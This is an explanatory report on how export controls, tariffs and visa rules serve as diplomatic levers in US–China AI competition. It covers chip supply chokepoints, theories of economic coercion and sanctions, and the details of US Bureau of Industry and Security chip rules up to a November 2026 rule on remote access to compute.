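# Export controls, tariffs and immigration policy as diplomatic levers in AI competition between states

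## What AI depends on and which states control it

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) depends on a few physical inputs and a fairly small pool of skilled people, and no country supplies all of them. Developers train a model by running very large amounts of data through specialised processors and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its answers improve. Answering users afterwards takes the same kind of processor. The computing power available for both jobs is usually called compute, and frontier models, the most capable at a given time, need a great deal of it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's compute from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

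Governments treat a lead in AI as a military and economic asset. A government that controls an input to AI can withhold it from a rival or offer it to an ally, and any government can tax imports or close its border to foreign students and engineers. The United States has used these powers mostly against China, and China has responded with measures of its own. Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea run parts of the supply chain that both countries need.

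### From design to data centre

An AI chip is a processor for training and running large AI models. It is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), which suits AI because it does many calculations at once. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of these GPUs. Epoch AI's estimates, cited in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google*, give Nvidia 62.5 per cent of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026. Google had 25.4 per cent, Amazon 4.6 and AMD 4.1, so four American companies designed nearly 97 per cent of the total. China's Huawei had 3.2 per cent. Epoch AI warns of significant uncertainty in these numbers, and it counts shipments for some companies and deliveries for others, but only a very large error would change which country leads.

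Washington can therefore restrict the design stage more directly than any other. It bans exports of Nvidia's most powerful GPUs to China, as The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports. Many developers have also built their work around CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, so switching suppliers is slow and expensive even when other chips are available.

Nvidia relies on other companies to make its chips, and those companies rely on ASML, in the Netherlands, for lithography machines, which draw a chip's circuits by projecting light onto a silicon wafer. The machines that draw the smallest features use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* puts ASML's share at 100 per cent of EUV machines and about 83 per cent of all lithography. This makes ASML a chokepoint, because a buyer it turns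 away cannot get an EUV machine elsewhere. Exports of these machines are also easier to police than exports of AI servers, which smugglers can move in unmarked boxes. ASML shipped only 48 EUV systems in 2025, and the most advanced weigh about 180 tons.

The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export its chipmaking machines. According to Hindustan Times' *The chip war behind Nvidia's Jenson Huang scandal*, the United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China, and ASML says it has never sold one to a customer there. Since September 2023 the company has also needed a Dutch licence to send China its most advanced deep ultraviolet machines, which use an older and less precise technology than EUV. A few months later the Dutch government partly revoked one such licence.

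Fabrication, the manufacture of the chip itself, happens mainly in Taiwan. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips to other companies' designs, including most of Nvidia's processors and many of its rivals'. In the second quarter of 2026 it took 72.5 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung of South Korea took 5.9 per cent and SMIC, the largest Chinese manufacturer, took 5.4 per cent. These figures include phone processors, power chips and many other products. TSMC's share of AI chips alone is probably higher, since AI orders have helped fill its advanced production lines to capacity. Taiwan's government can require licences for exports from the island.

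AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits close to the chip and can feed it data fast enough. Three companies supply it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50 per cent of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 and the American company Micron 18 (the figures are rounded). SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so the South Korean government can restrict exports from Korea by firms that hold more than four-fifths of the market. China's position is better in ordinary working memory (DRAM), where its main producer, CXMT, had 9 per cent of revenue in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

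Three of the stages so far lie mostly outside the United States, but American law reaches into all of them. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad if their production involves certain American technology, software or equipment. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how the US Commerce Department asserted authority over ASML's equipment until the Dutch government introduced comparable controls. An ally in this position still has the formal power to decide its own controls, but less freedom in using it.

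A computer maker then builds the finished chip into a server, which it sells to a data centre or to a cloud company that rents out compute. Training a frontier model takes many chips linked together. Google, for instance, links its Ironwood chips in groups of 9,216. American companies also own most of this last stage. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

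A data centre may be subject to claims of authority from both the government of the country where it stands and the government of the country where its operator is headquartered. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, cite an industry estimate that 54 per cent of world compute capacity is in the United States. They also identified the operators of 775 existing and planned projects elsewhere, where they could. American companies operated 48 per cent of these by investment value, and 56 per cent of those with a reported AI purpose. Chinese companies operated 5 per cent of the total value. These figures are rough because the data stop in 2024, are thin on China, and lack an operator for about a third of the investment value. Still, a country that builds a data centre at home to escape foreign control may find that the operator is subject to US authority.

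### Minerals and people

Chips also depend on materials that governments have begun to withhold. Gallium, a metal obtained from refining aluminium ore, is used in certain semiconductors, as is germanium. China accounts for 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to US Geological Survey estimates for 2025 reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It accounts for about 80 per cent of natural graphite, but only 36 per cent of mined antimony. China also dominates the market for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking.

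China's Commerce Ministry decides on these exports. It banned shipments of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in response to American chip controls. It suspended the ban in November 2025, after the two countries' leaders agreed to a trade truce in South Korea, and on 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027.

AI also depends on trained researchers, who design the chips and the models. They are harder to control than goods because they can change employers and carry knowledge that customs officers cannot inspect. Every state decides which foreigners may enter, study and work on its territory, so the United States can block foreign researchers from coming to work in American laboratories. China can stop its own citizens from leaving on national security grounds. Export law also applies to what researchers share with each other. If an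 engineer in California shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague there, American law treats this as an export to the colleague's country, known as a deemed export.

### The instruments and who decides on them

An export control forbids sending a listed item or technical knowledge to certain destinations, users or uses without government permission. The best-known AI example is from 7 October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China.

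The government may refuse an export licence, attach conditions to it or delay it. In a March 2026 CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies, 56 per cent reported average waits of more than 180 days for American licences. According to Mahadik's *Jensen Huang controversy*, Washington agreed in 2026 to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is not its best chip, provided that the US government received 25 per cent of the sales. Chinese regulators then blocked the imports to protect their own industry. According to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026), Beijing requires Chinese companies to seek approval even for Nvidia chips that American rules allow, so a sale may need approval from both governments.

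A tariff is a tax on imports, paid by the importer. Some of the cost falls on buyers in the importing country and some on foreign sellers, who lose orders or cut their prices. On 10 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced a 100 per cent tariff on all Chinese goods, to start on 1 November. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* describes this as a response to China's new controls on rare earths. The two countries reached a truce before the tariff was due to start.

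A visa restriction limits who may enter a country, for how long, and for what study or work. In May 2020 Trump suspended the entry of Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support "military-civil fusion", China's strategy of removing barriers between civilian technology and the defence industry. Under this rule, a doctoral student in machine learning from a university with military contracts could lose a place at an American laboratory.

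The authority to use these instruments sits in different offices:

| Instrument | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls and licences | The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The Commerce Ministry, under the Export Control Law of 2020 |
| Tariffs | Congress holds the power but has delegated much of it to the president, who often acts on investigations by the Commerce Department or the US Trade Representative | The State Council (the cabinet), through its Customs Tariff Commission |
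| Visas | The State Department issues visas; the Department of Homeland Security rules on most work petitions and admits people at the border; the president can suspend entry for whole groups | Embassies and consulates under the Foreign Ministry issue visas; the National Immigration Administration handles entry, residence and exit |

### Denial, leverage and inducement

The wording of a measure often reveals little about what a government wants from it. A licence requirement on AI chips, for example, can serve at least three purposes, which differ in what the government would accept in return for lifting the requirement.

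A state pursuing denial aims to keep a capability from a rival, whatever the rival offers in return. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the October 2022 chip controls in these terms, saying that China used such chips to produce advanced military systems.

Leverage means using a measure, or a promise to lift it, to obtain a concession. In spring 2025 the United States restricted sales to China of chip-design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics. Ethane is easy to buy elsewhere and has no close link to weapons, so restricting it does not look like an attempt to deny China a capability. Washington dropped both measures in June, when China agreed to license rare-earth exports again.

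A government uses inducement when it offers access to goods, markets or visas in return for cooperation. For example, a country may receive AI chips because it has promised to keep them from Chinese users. Relaxing an old control can also be an inducement. Just Security suggests that Washington could offer, in trade talks, to lift restrictions on certain machine tools and civil nuclear items that are already widely available.

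Outsiders cannot always tell which purpose a control serves. Nvidia designed the H20, a slower chip, for the Chinese market after the United States tightened its limits in 2023. Washington later restricted that chip too, then allowed sales again in summer 2025. CSIS counts this reversal among the American concessions in the June bargain, which would mean the restriction served as leverage, at least by the end. Chinese officials said the United States had acted on its own initiative. If so, Washington may simply have decided that the H20 was no longer worth denying to China. The administration also asked Nvidia and AMD for 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales in China, which looks like a fourth purpose, raising money.

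This kind of bargaining departs from past US practice. During the Cold War, the United States coordinated export controls with its allies through a committee called COCOM. Since 1996 it has done so through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree by consensus on lists of goods with both civilian and military uses. The United States did not normally negotiate over these controls in trade talks, and CSIS makes the stronger claim that they were "never treated as bargaining chips". China, by contrast, restricted rare-earth exports to Japan during a political dispute in 2010.

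## How a trade or visa measure becomes bargaining power

A government that threatens to restrict trade or visas gains bargaining power only if the other side would find the loss hard to bear. The economist Albert Hirschman worked out much of this reasoning in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945).

### Dependence and network hubs

Hirschman distinguished two ways that trade makes a state more powerful. Imports can strengthen it directly, for instance by supplying metal for weapons. Trade also gives the state influence over its partners, because it can interrupt the trade. This influence is greatest when a partner gains a lot from the trade and would find it slow and painful to replace.

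Trading partners often depend on each other unequally. Sales worth a tenth of a small country's income may hardly matter to the large country that buys them, so only the large country can comfortably threaten to stop the trade. Similarly, a country that sends many of its best doctoral students to American universities depends on American visas, though the universities also depend on the students.

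Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports that the economists Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions with modern data. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less influence than the size of its economy would suggest.

That result may understate American power over chips, some of which does not come from trade between the United States and the target. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, look at the networks that carry money, data and goods around the world. These networks tend to develop a few hubs with far more connections than any other point. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to gather information about rivals or to cut them off, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon and chokepoint effects. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses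 of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage a state gets from its position in the network.

Farrell and Newman argue that, to gain bargaining power from a hub, a state needs both authority over it and domestic institutions through which it can give orders to the companies that run it. In financial messaging, which banks use to arrange transfers, they found that the United States and its allies could both gather information and cut others off, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the US government could make American companies hand over information, but it had no institutions for ordering them to exclude another country.

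For AI chips, the foreign direct product rule in export control law extends American authority to hubs abroad, such as TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Licensing also produces a modest panopticon effect, since a company that applies for a licence has to tell the government who will receive the goods and what they are for.

Farrell and Newman argued against an older view, which they associate with the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that global networks have several possible hubs and that lopsided dependence shrinks as other countries fill the gaps. Both sides could be right about the same hub at different times, because a chokepoint is temporary but still powerful if rivals need fifteen years to replace it.

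### When a target concedes

Dependence produces a concession only if the target believes that conceding will spare it the harm. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats, that "any coercive threat requires corresponding assurances". Someone who says "One more step and I shoot" must also convey that stopping will prevent the shot, because otherwise the listener has no reason to stop.

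A simple model makes the point more exact. Call the state that makes the threat the sender, and let:

- h be the harm that the measure does to the target;
- c be the cost to the target of conceding;
- p be the chance that the sender imposes the measure if the target refuses;
- q be the chance that the sender imposes it anyway after the target concedes.

Refusing costs the target p × h on average. Conceding costs it c, plus q × h. The target therefore does better by conceding when

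(p − q) × h > c

For a measure already in force, p is the chance that it stays after a refusal, and q is the chance that it stays or returns after a concession.

Suppose, for illustration, that h is 10, c is 5 and p is 0.8. If q is 0.1, the left side is 7, which exceeds 5, so the target concedes. If q is 0.4, the left side is only 4, so the target refuses, even though the threat is equally likely and harmful in both cases. The two sides are equal when q is 0.3.

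Senders cannot easily raise p and lower q together. A powerful state's threats are believable because it can carry them out with little harm to itself, but it can just as easily make a new demand after the target gives in. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, argues that such a state needs a reputation for restraint, which it earns by leaving alone the countries that gave in to it before. In the model, a sender that becomes more menacing might raise p from 0.8 to 0.95 and q from 0.1 to 0.5. The left side then falls from 7 to 4.5, and the target refuses the demand.

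An experiment tested this idea by having Americans respond to a hypothetical confrontation with China. They were more likely to accept China's demands when both its threats and its assurances were credible. Making China more powerful made its threats more credible and its assurances less so, while a history of restraint made its assurances more credible. The experiment supports the logic, but it doesn't show how large these effects would be between governments, because the respondents were citizens reading a scenario rather than ministers in a crisis.

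Real disputes fit this logic, though none isolates its effect. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States would not promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up forbidden weapons. Libya's Muammar Gaddafi received assurances that the United States would not seek to remove him, and he dismantled his nuclear programme. The United States used military force against his government in 2011 anyway, which gave later targets a reason to discount such promises. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calculates that strong states prevail only a third of the time, and argues that they often fail because targets expect punishment even if they comply.

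Allies can have the same worry about AI. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, warn that a state where companies build frontier models can cut off access to them within days, even for allies.

The form of the demand also matters. Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to stop a target from starting something, from "compellence", which aims to make it act. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely without being carried out, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, and the target has to know how much will satisfy the sender. "Stop selling these chips to that company" makes this fairly clear, whereas "cooperate on technology security" could lead to one demand after another. A target that cannot tell when the demands will stop will assign a high value to q.

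Schelling's example of economic pressure meets these conditions. In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against the wishes of their allies, and said they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Harry Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley, and the French withdrew. They had no other source of supplies, knew exactly what Truman wanted, and could reasonably expect deliveries to resume because the two countries were allies.

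### Substitutes, rivals and the sender's own costs

Leverage can also run out. A target that loses a supplier looks for another one, redesigns its products or starts making the goods itself, so h falls. Suppose h falls by 20 per cent a year in the example above, with q still at 0.1. After one year h is 8 and the left side is 5.6, just enough to produce a concession. After two years h is 6.4 and the left side is 4.48, so the target refuses.

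The 20 per cent is an invented figure, and real rates differ widely between goods. Harm can also grow for a while. A country that cannot buy the newest chips may be one generation behind at first and two later. A sender that expects h to fall should press its demand early, while leaving the target enough time to comply. Schelling noted that a deadline can be too short to meet, or so long that the target has no need to comply.

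The cost of conceding, c, depends partly on who is asking. Drezner's earlier work on sanctions offers an explanation of why allies concede more readily than rivals. A government that concedes to a rival loses what it hands over, and it also enters the next dispute weaker and with a reputation for yielding. An ally expects fewer disputes, so it can judge the demand more on its merits. If the prospect of further disputes raises c from 5 to 8, a threat worth 7 would move an ally but not a rival. The same prospect makes the sender more willing to use sanctions, so states tend to be most eager to apply economic pressure to rivals, where it yields least.

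Drezner contrasted two cases from the early 1990s. United Nations sanctions cost Iraq about half of its pre-war national product, but Iraq still refused to leave Kuwait. The United States put much milder pressure on Israel, withholding $10 billion in loan guarantees until Israel froze new settlements in the occupied territories. Israel agreed in August 1992, but only after voters had replaced the government that refused. The stakes were so different that these two cases are weak evidence on their own. But Drezner also found that, among the former Soviet states, Russia's allies conceded more to its economic pressure than its adversaries did.

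If this holds for AI, Washington should get more from the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan than from China with the same pressure. That advantage may not last if Washington uses it often, because an ally that faces a new demand every year will start to expect more of them.

These measures also hurt the sender. A chip ban reduces its chipmakers' sales, a tariff raises its importers' costs, and a visa ban deprives its laboratories of researchers. A compelling measure often has to stay in place until the target gives way, so Schelling concluded that it must be "tolerable to the initiator" for that long. A target that expects the sender to give up because of this harm will lower its estimate of p. If p drops to 0.55 in the original example, the left side is 4.5 and the target can wait.

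A government can show that it is serious by accepting the cost of its own measure, although the prospect of bearing that cost for years invites doubt about its commitment. Baldwin, in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice*, points out that the American grain embargo of 1980 made President Jimmy Carter's objection to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan more credible than a diplomatic protest would have been.

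Some measures benefit the sender directly. A tariff brings in revenue and protects domestic factories, so a government may be happy to impose it. That raises p, but it also raises q, because the government will be tempted to keep the tariff after the target has made concessions to have it removed.

### Denial against leverage

This problem is worse for export controls on AI chips, because their only purpose may be to keep the chips from a rival. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the same book, Schelling separates brute force, which takes something or blocks it, from coercion, which makes another party choose to give it up. In his example, a jail meant to keep criminals off the streets is judged by how many it holds, while one meant to frighten people into obeying the law succeeds if it is nearly empty.

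A chip control can be judged as denial, by how much computing power it keeps from the rival, or as leverage, by whether the rival makes a concession, ideally before the control takes effect. Pape (1997) makes much the same distinction in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*. He excludes embargoes that aim only to hold back an adversary's military because they are "not contingent, and therefore not coercive".

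The two purposes conflict because a government can trade a control away only by giving up the denial it provides. Let d be the value to the sender of denying the rival these chips, and s the cost of the control to the sender itself, mainly in lost sales. Lifting the control gives up d and saves s, so the sender gains from a deal only if the concession is worth more to it than d − s. If d is 6 and s is 2 (again as an illustration), any concession worth more than 4 is enough. If d is 12, the concession has to be worth more than 10, and the target may be unable or unwilling to offer that much.

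A government can give up part of a measure, for example by allowing sales of a slower chip, but then it can bargain only with that part. The exchange may also be hard to reverse. If the deal collapses, chips already delivered to a data centre stay there, while the other government can stop licensing the mineral exports it promised.

The more convincingly a government argues that a control is vital to national security, the less reason the target has to think that any concession will end it, so q goes up. If the government then trades the control away, allies that adopted similar rules on security grounds may wonder whether the danger was real. Washington has run into both problems in its talks with Beijing since 2025.

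Schelling wrote that coercion cannot work if the two sides' interests are completely opposed. The state imposing a measure must want a concession from the target more than it wants to hurt the target. By this reasoning, the best goods to restrict for bargaining are those the target badly needs and the restricting state doesn't mind supplying, such as the ethane that the United States restricted in 2025. The most advanced AI chips are a poor choice for a government that believes they will decide a military contest, because it would not want to supply them in return for a concession.

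### The record of economic sanctions

Scholars have argued for decades over how often economic pressure works. The National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) notes that some scholars count the sanctions on Cuba, Rhodesia and other countries as successes, while others count the same cases as failures. Much of the disagreement comes from how they define success.

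Most other counts of how often sanctions succeed start from the one by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. The 1990 edition of their study covers 115 sanctions episodes since 1914. They gave each episode two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender achieved its aims and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted a result of 9 or more as a success, so an episode needed at least a 3 on both. By this measure, about a third of the episodes, 40 in all, succeeded.

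The success rate varied with the goal. Attempts to destabilise a government succeeded in 52 per cent of cases, and demands for modest policy changes in 33 per cent. Efforts to impair a country's military potential, the goal closest to denial, succeeded in only 20 per cent, but there were just ten such cases, including both world wars.

Pape went back over the forty successes with a stricter test. The target had to concede a significant part of what the sender demanded, and do so after the sender had threatened or imposed sanctions. There also had to be no more credible explanation for the change. He sorted the cases as follows:

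| Pape's verdict on the 40 successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Force, the threat of force or a foreign-sponsored coup decided the outcome | 18 |
| The target did not make the concessions demanded | 8 |
| The case was a trade dispute, not a sanction | 6 |
| The evidence does not settle what caused the outcome | 3 |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 |

Five successes in 115 episodes is a rate of about 4 per cent. Some of Pape's corrections are hard to dispute. The original study counted Indian sanctions on the princely state of Hyderabad in 1948 as a success, although Indian troops had conquered it in four days. It also credited sanctions with making Greece back down in 1925, but the League of Nations had rejected sanctions and chosen a show of naval force.

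Other corrections rest more on judgement. Pape attributes the British and French retreat in the Suez crisis of 1956 to a Soviet nuclear threat, while many historians give more weight to American financial pressure on Britain. His rule for mixed cases also favours military explanations. If a target gives way long after sanctions begin but soon after a military threat, he credits the threat unless the target's leaders said otherwise at the time.

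In *Economic Statecraft* (1985) and again in his later article, Baldwin objects that a success rate alone cannot tell a government whether to use sanctions. The government also needs to know what the measure would cost, what is at stake for each side and how the alternatives compare. Estimates of the success rate for states that start wars range only from 40 to 72 per cent, and wars usually cost far more, so a rate of one in three for sanctions is not as low as it sounds. Baldwin would also count harm to a target that never gives in as a partial success. He borrows Schelling's example of someone who buys a bullet and whose enemy buys a bulletproof vest. If the vest was expensive, the bullet was a good investment even though it killed no one.

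Pape replies that if harming the target counts as success, sanctions can hardly fail. His argument is better on the question of bargaining power, since a measure that only harms the target has not obtained anything from it. Baldwin's approach suits denial better, because a government that restricts chips to slow a rival is trying to harm it, and should ask whether the harm to itself is smaller.

Pape's 4 per cent figure is not a forecast for AI trade measures either. His definition of sanctions excluded trade disputes, in which he accepted that economic pressure can be useful. Several things governments now seek through chip controls and tariffs, such as factory investment or export licences for minerals, are closer to trade concessions than to military withdrawal.

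Both counts probably miss some successes as well. Schelling observed that successful threats are the ones nobody has to carry out, and Drezner found that states coerce allies much more quietly than they coerce adversaries. A government that changes its export rules after a private warning has good reason to present the decision as its own.

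## How United States chip export controls work

American law requires a licence to sell AI chips to China rather than banning the sale outright, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announces in advance how it will treat applications. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes the 2024 "prohibition" on selling China advanced memory as a licence requirement under which the government presumes it will refuse applications. BIS can therefore loosen or tighten a control without changing the list of goods, which makes these controls easier to bargain with than a ban passed by Congress.

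A company that wants to ship a chip has to establish what the chip can do, where it is going, who ultimately owns the buyer and what the buyer will use it for. If these facts mean the company needs a licence, officials review its application.

### What the chip can do

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula in its technical notes:

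TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Running an AI model is mostly multiplying numbers and adding up the results. One multiplication and one addition make a multiply-accumulate operation, and MacTOPS is how many trillions of these a chip can perform each second. The formula multiplies by 2 because chipmakers usually count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is how many bits each number takes up.

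Nvidia's H100, a GPU that went on sale in 2022, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which is 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. So its score is

TPP = 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824

On 8-bit numbers the H100 runs twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the score hardly changes.

The main control starts at 4,800 TPP, or about three-tenths of an H100. BIS also calculates a chip's performance density by dividing its TPP by its area in square millimetres. A chip with at least 1,600 TPP falls under the same control if its density is 5.92 or more. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that BIS added the density test to stop buyers from getting round the limit by linking many smaller chips.

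A lower tier covers some weaker chips, starting at 2,400 TPP, or at 1,600 TPP for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Designers can get close to these thresholds without reaching them. Nvidia's H20 has about 2,368 TPP, just under 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 is just under 3.2.

### Chips made outside the United States

The foreign direct product rule applies US export controls to some chips made abroad, such as those TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan, even if they reach China without passing through the United States. The rule can cover an item if it was made directly with certain American technology or software, or if the factory that made it, or a major piece of equipment in that factory, is itself a product of such technology. Advanced chip factories depend on American equipment, so in practice the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can claim authority over most of the world's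 AI chips.

BIS has written several versions of the rule, each for particular goods, buyers or destinations. One covers sales to Huawei. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the German company Bosch sold Huawei and its affiliates about $72 million of sensors and automotive software between 2020 and 2024 without the required licence. Bosch had made the goods outside the United States and shipped them from abroad. It reported itself and agreed in June 2026 to a penalty of about $36 million.

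### Where the chip is going and who owns the buyer

BIS sorts countries into groups. Until November 2026, exporting AI chips to about forty countries required a licence, whoever the buyer was. More than twenty countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, are under a US arms embargo, and BIS treats Macau the same way for AI chips. Under the 2023 rules, BIS presumed it would refuse licence applications for these destinations. It presumed it would approve applications for the rest of the forty, such as Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan, unless the buyer had a parent company in an embargoed country.

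Since 17 November 2023, BIS has also required a licence for AI chips going anywhere outside the United States if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, is headquartered in an embargoed country or Macau. BIS added this test because a Chinese company could easily avoid controls based on destination alone by opening a subsidiary in Singapore.

BIS also puts organisations on its Entity List for acting against US national security or foreign policy. Suppliers then need a licence to send them controlled American items, and BIS usually presumes that it will refuse these licences too. Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chipmaking equipment, sent machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a Chinese firm that BIS had listed in 2020. In February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum of twice the value of the shipments.

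A list of organisations can miss subsidiaries that have different names. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed organisations. China objected strongly, and after the two countries reached their truce, BIS suspended the change for a year from 10 November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

### What the chip is for, and how officials review the application

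Some goods need a licence only because of what the buyer will do with them. Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022) describes how BIS restricted any item under its authority if it was going into a Chinese supercomputer or certain Chinese chip factories. These rules depend on what the exporter knows. In export law "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking.

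BIS can also impose licence requirements without issuing a general rule. It sends an individual company an "is-informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for certain goods or customers, and the requirement applies at once. Nvidia received one in August 2022, weeks before the first general rule on AI chips, and another in April 2025 for its H20 chip. BIS also used letters to impose the restrictions on chip-design software and ethane that Washington traded away in June 2025.

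BIS reviews each application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. It may presume approval, presume refusal or decide case by case. On 13 January 2026 BIS moved some exports to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, well over the TPP limit.

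BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the applicant to show that the sale will not reduce the chip production available to US customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. It also caps sales to China at half the volume the seller supplies to US customers. The H200 remained a controlled chip throughout.

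### From the October 2022 rule to the May 2026 statement

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Within weeks Nvidia released modified versions for China that needed no licence, according to Mint's *AI chip curbs trigger rare public fight*. A year later BIS dropped the data-exchange test and added tests of performance density and of where a buyer's parent company is headquartered. Nvidia then redesigned its chips again.

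In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory and added two more foreign direct product rules. The aim was to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its efforts to build its own chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024).

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Because the rule had moved part of the 2023 headquarters test into its worldwide licence requirement, exporters began to ask whether BIS had stopped enforcing that test too.

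BIS answered a year later, on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It said that the licence requirement still applied to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in an embargoed country or Macau, even if the companies themselves were elsewhere. Suppliers therefore needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, as they had since 2023. BIS added that genuine data-centre operators could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

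### The November 2026 rule

The May statement dealt with companies that receive chips, but a Chinese company could still rent time on chips in someone else's data centre. BIS had advised that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user, so the service fell outside export law. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this gap to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand as leading importers of AI chips, though it adds that smugglers probably moved some of those chips on to China.

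BIS released a 132-page interim final rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. An interim final rule binds companies before the agency takes comments, which in this case were due by 19 January 2027.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send AI chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre that it knows will give companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. In H100s, this is

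12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a rounder figure of about 750. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), calls the threshold "notably low" and says the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. The threshold is also low by the standards of frontier training, since one linked group of 9,216 Google Ironwood chips comes to about 340 million TPP, or 28 times the threshold.

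An operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading customers over several sites. BIS counts data centres together if they share workloads and resources as a single system, even if the link between them is only digital.

### Ownership checks and changes of use

Before shipping to a foreign data centre, suppliers must now ask what checks it makes on its clients, including whether anyone from an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or is unable to answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) observes that the reference to control seems to go further than the headquarters test, which was based on ownership.

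The controls also cover indirect access. If a data centre rents chips to a Singaporean company with no Chinese owners, and that company uses them to train a model for a firm in Shenzhen, the computing power is "for" a Chinese company. The data centre then needs a licence if it has reason to know of the arrangement and the total computing power is above the threshold.

The licence requirement continues to apply after delivery. A data centre that starts with European customers and later takes on Chinese ones may cross the threshold without buying any new chips. BIS treats that change of use as a transfer, for which the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. American operators are not exempt. A foreign manufacturer that builds controlled chips into its own servers for this use cannot rely on the usual allowance for small amounts of American content.

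BIS exempts computing power that serves only "commercial recommender systems", the tools that shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and content. To qualify, the supplier must report the arrangement and the system must not generate anything new. The exemption lets a Chinese shopping site rent chips abroad to recommend products, but not to train a chatbot.

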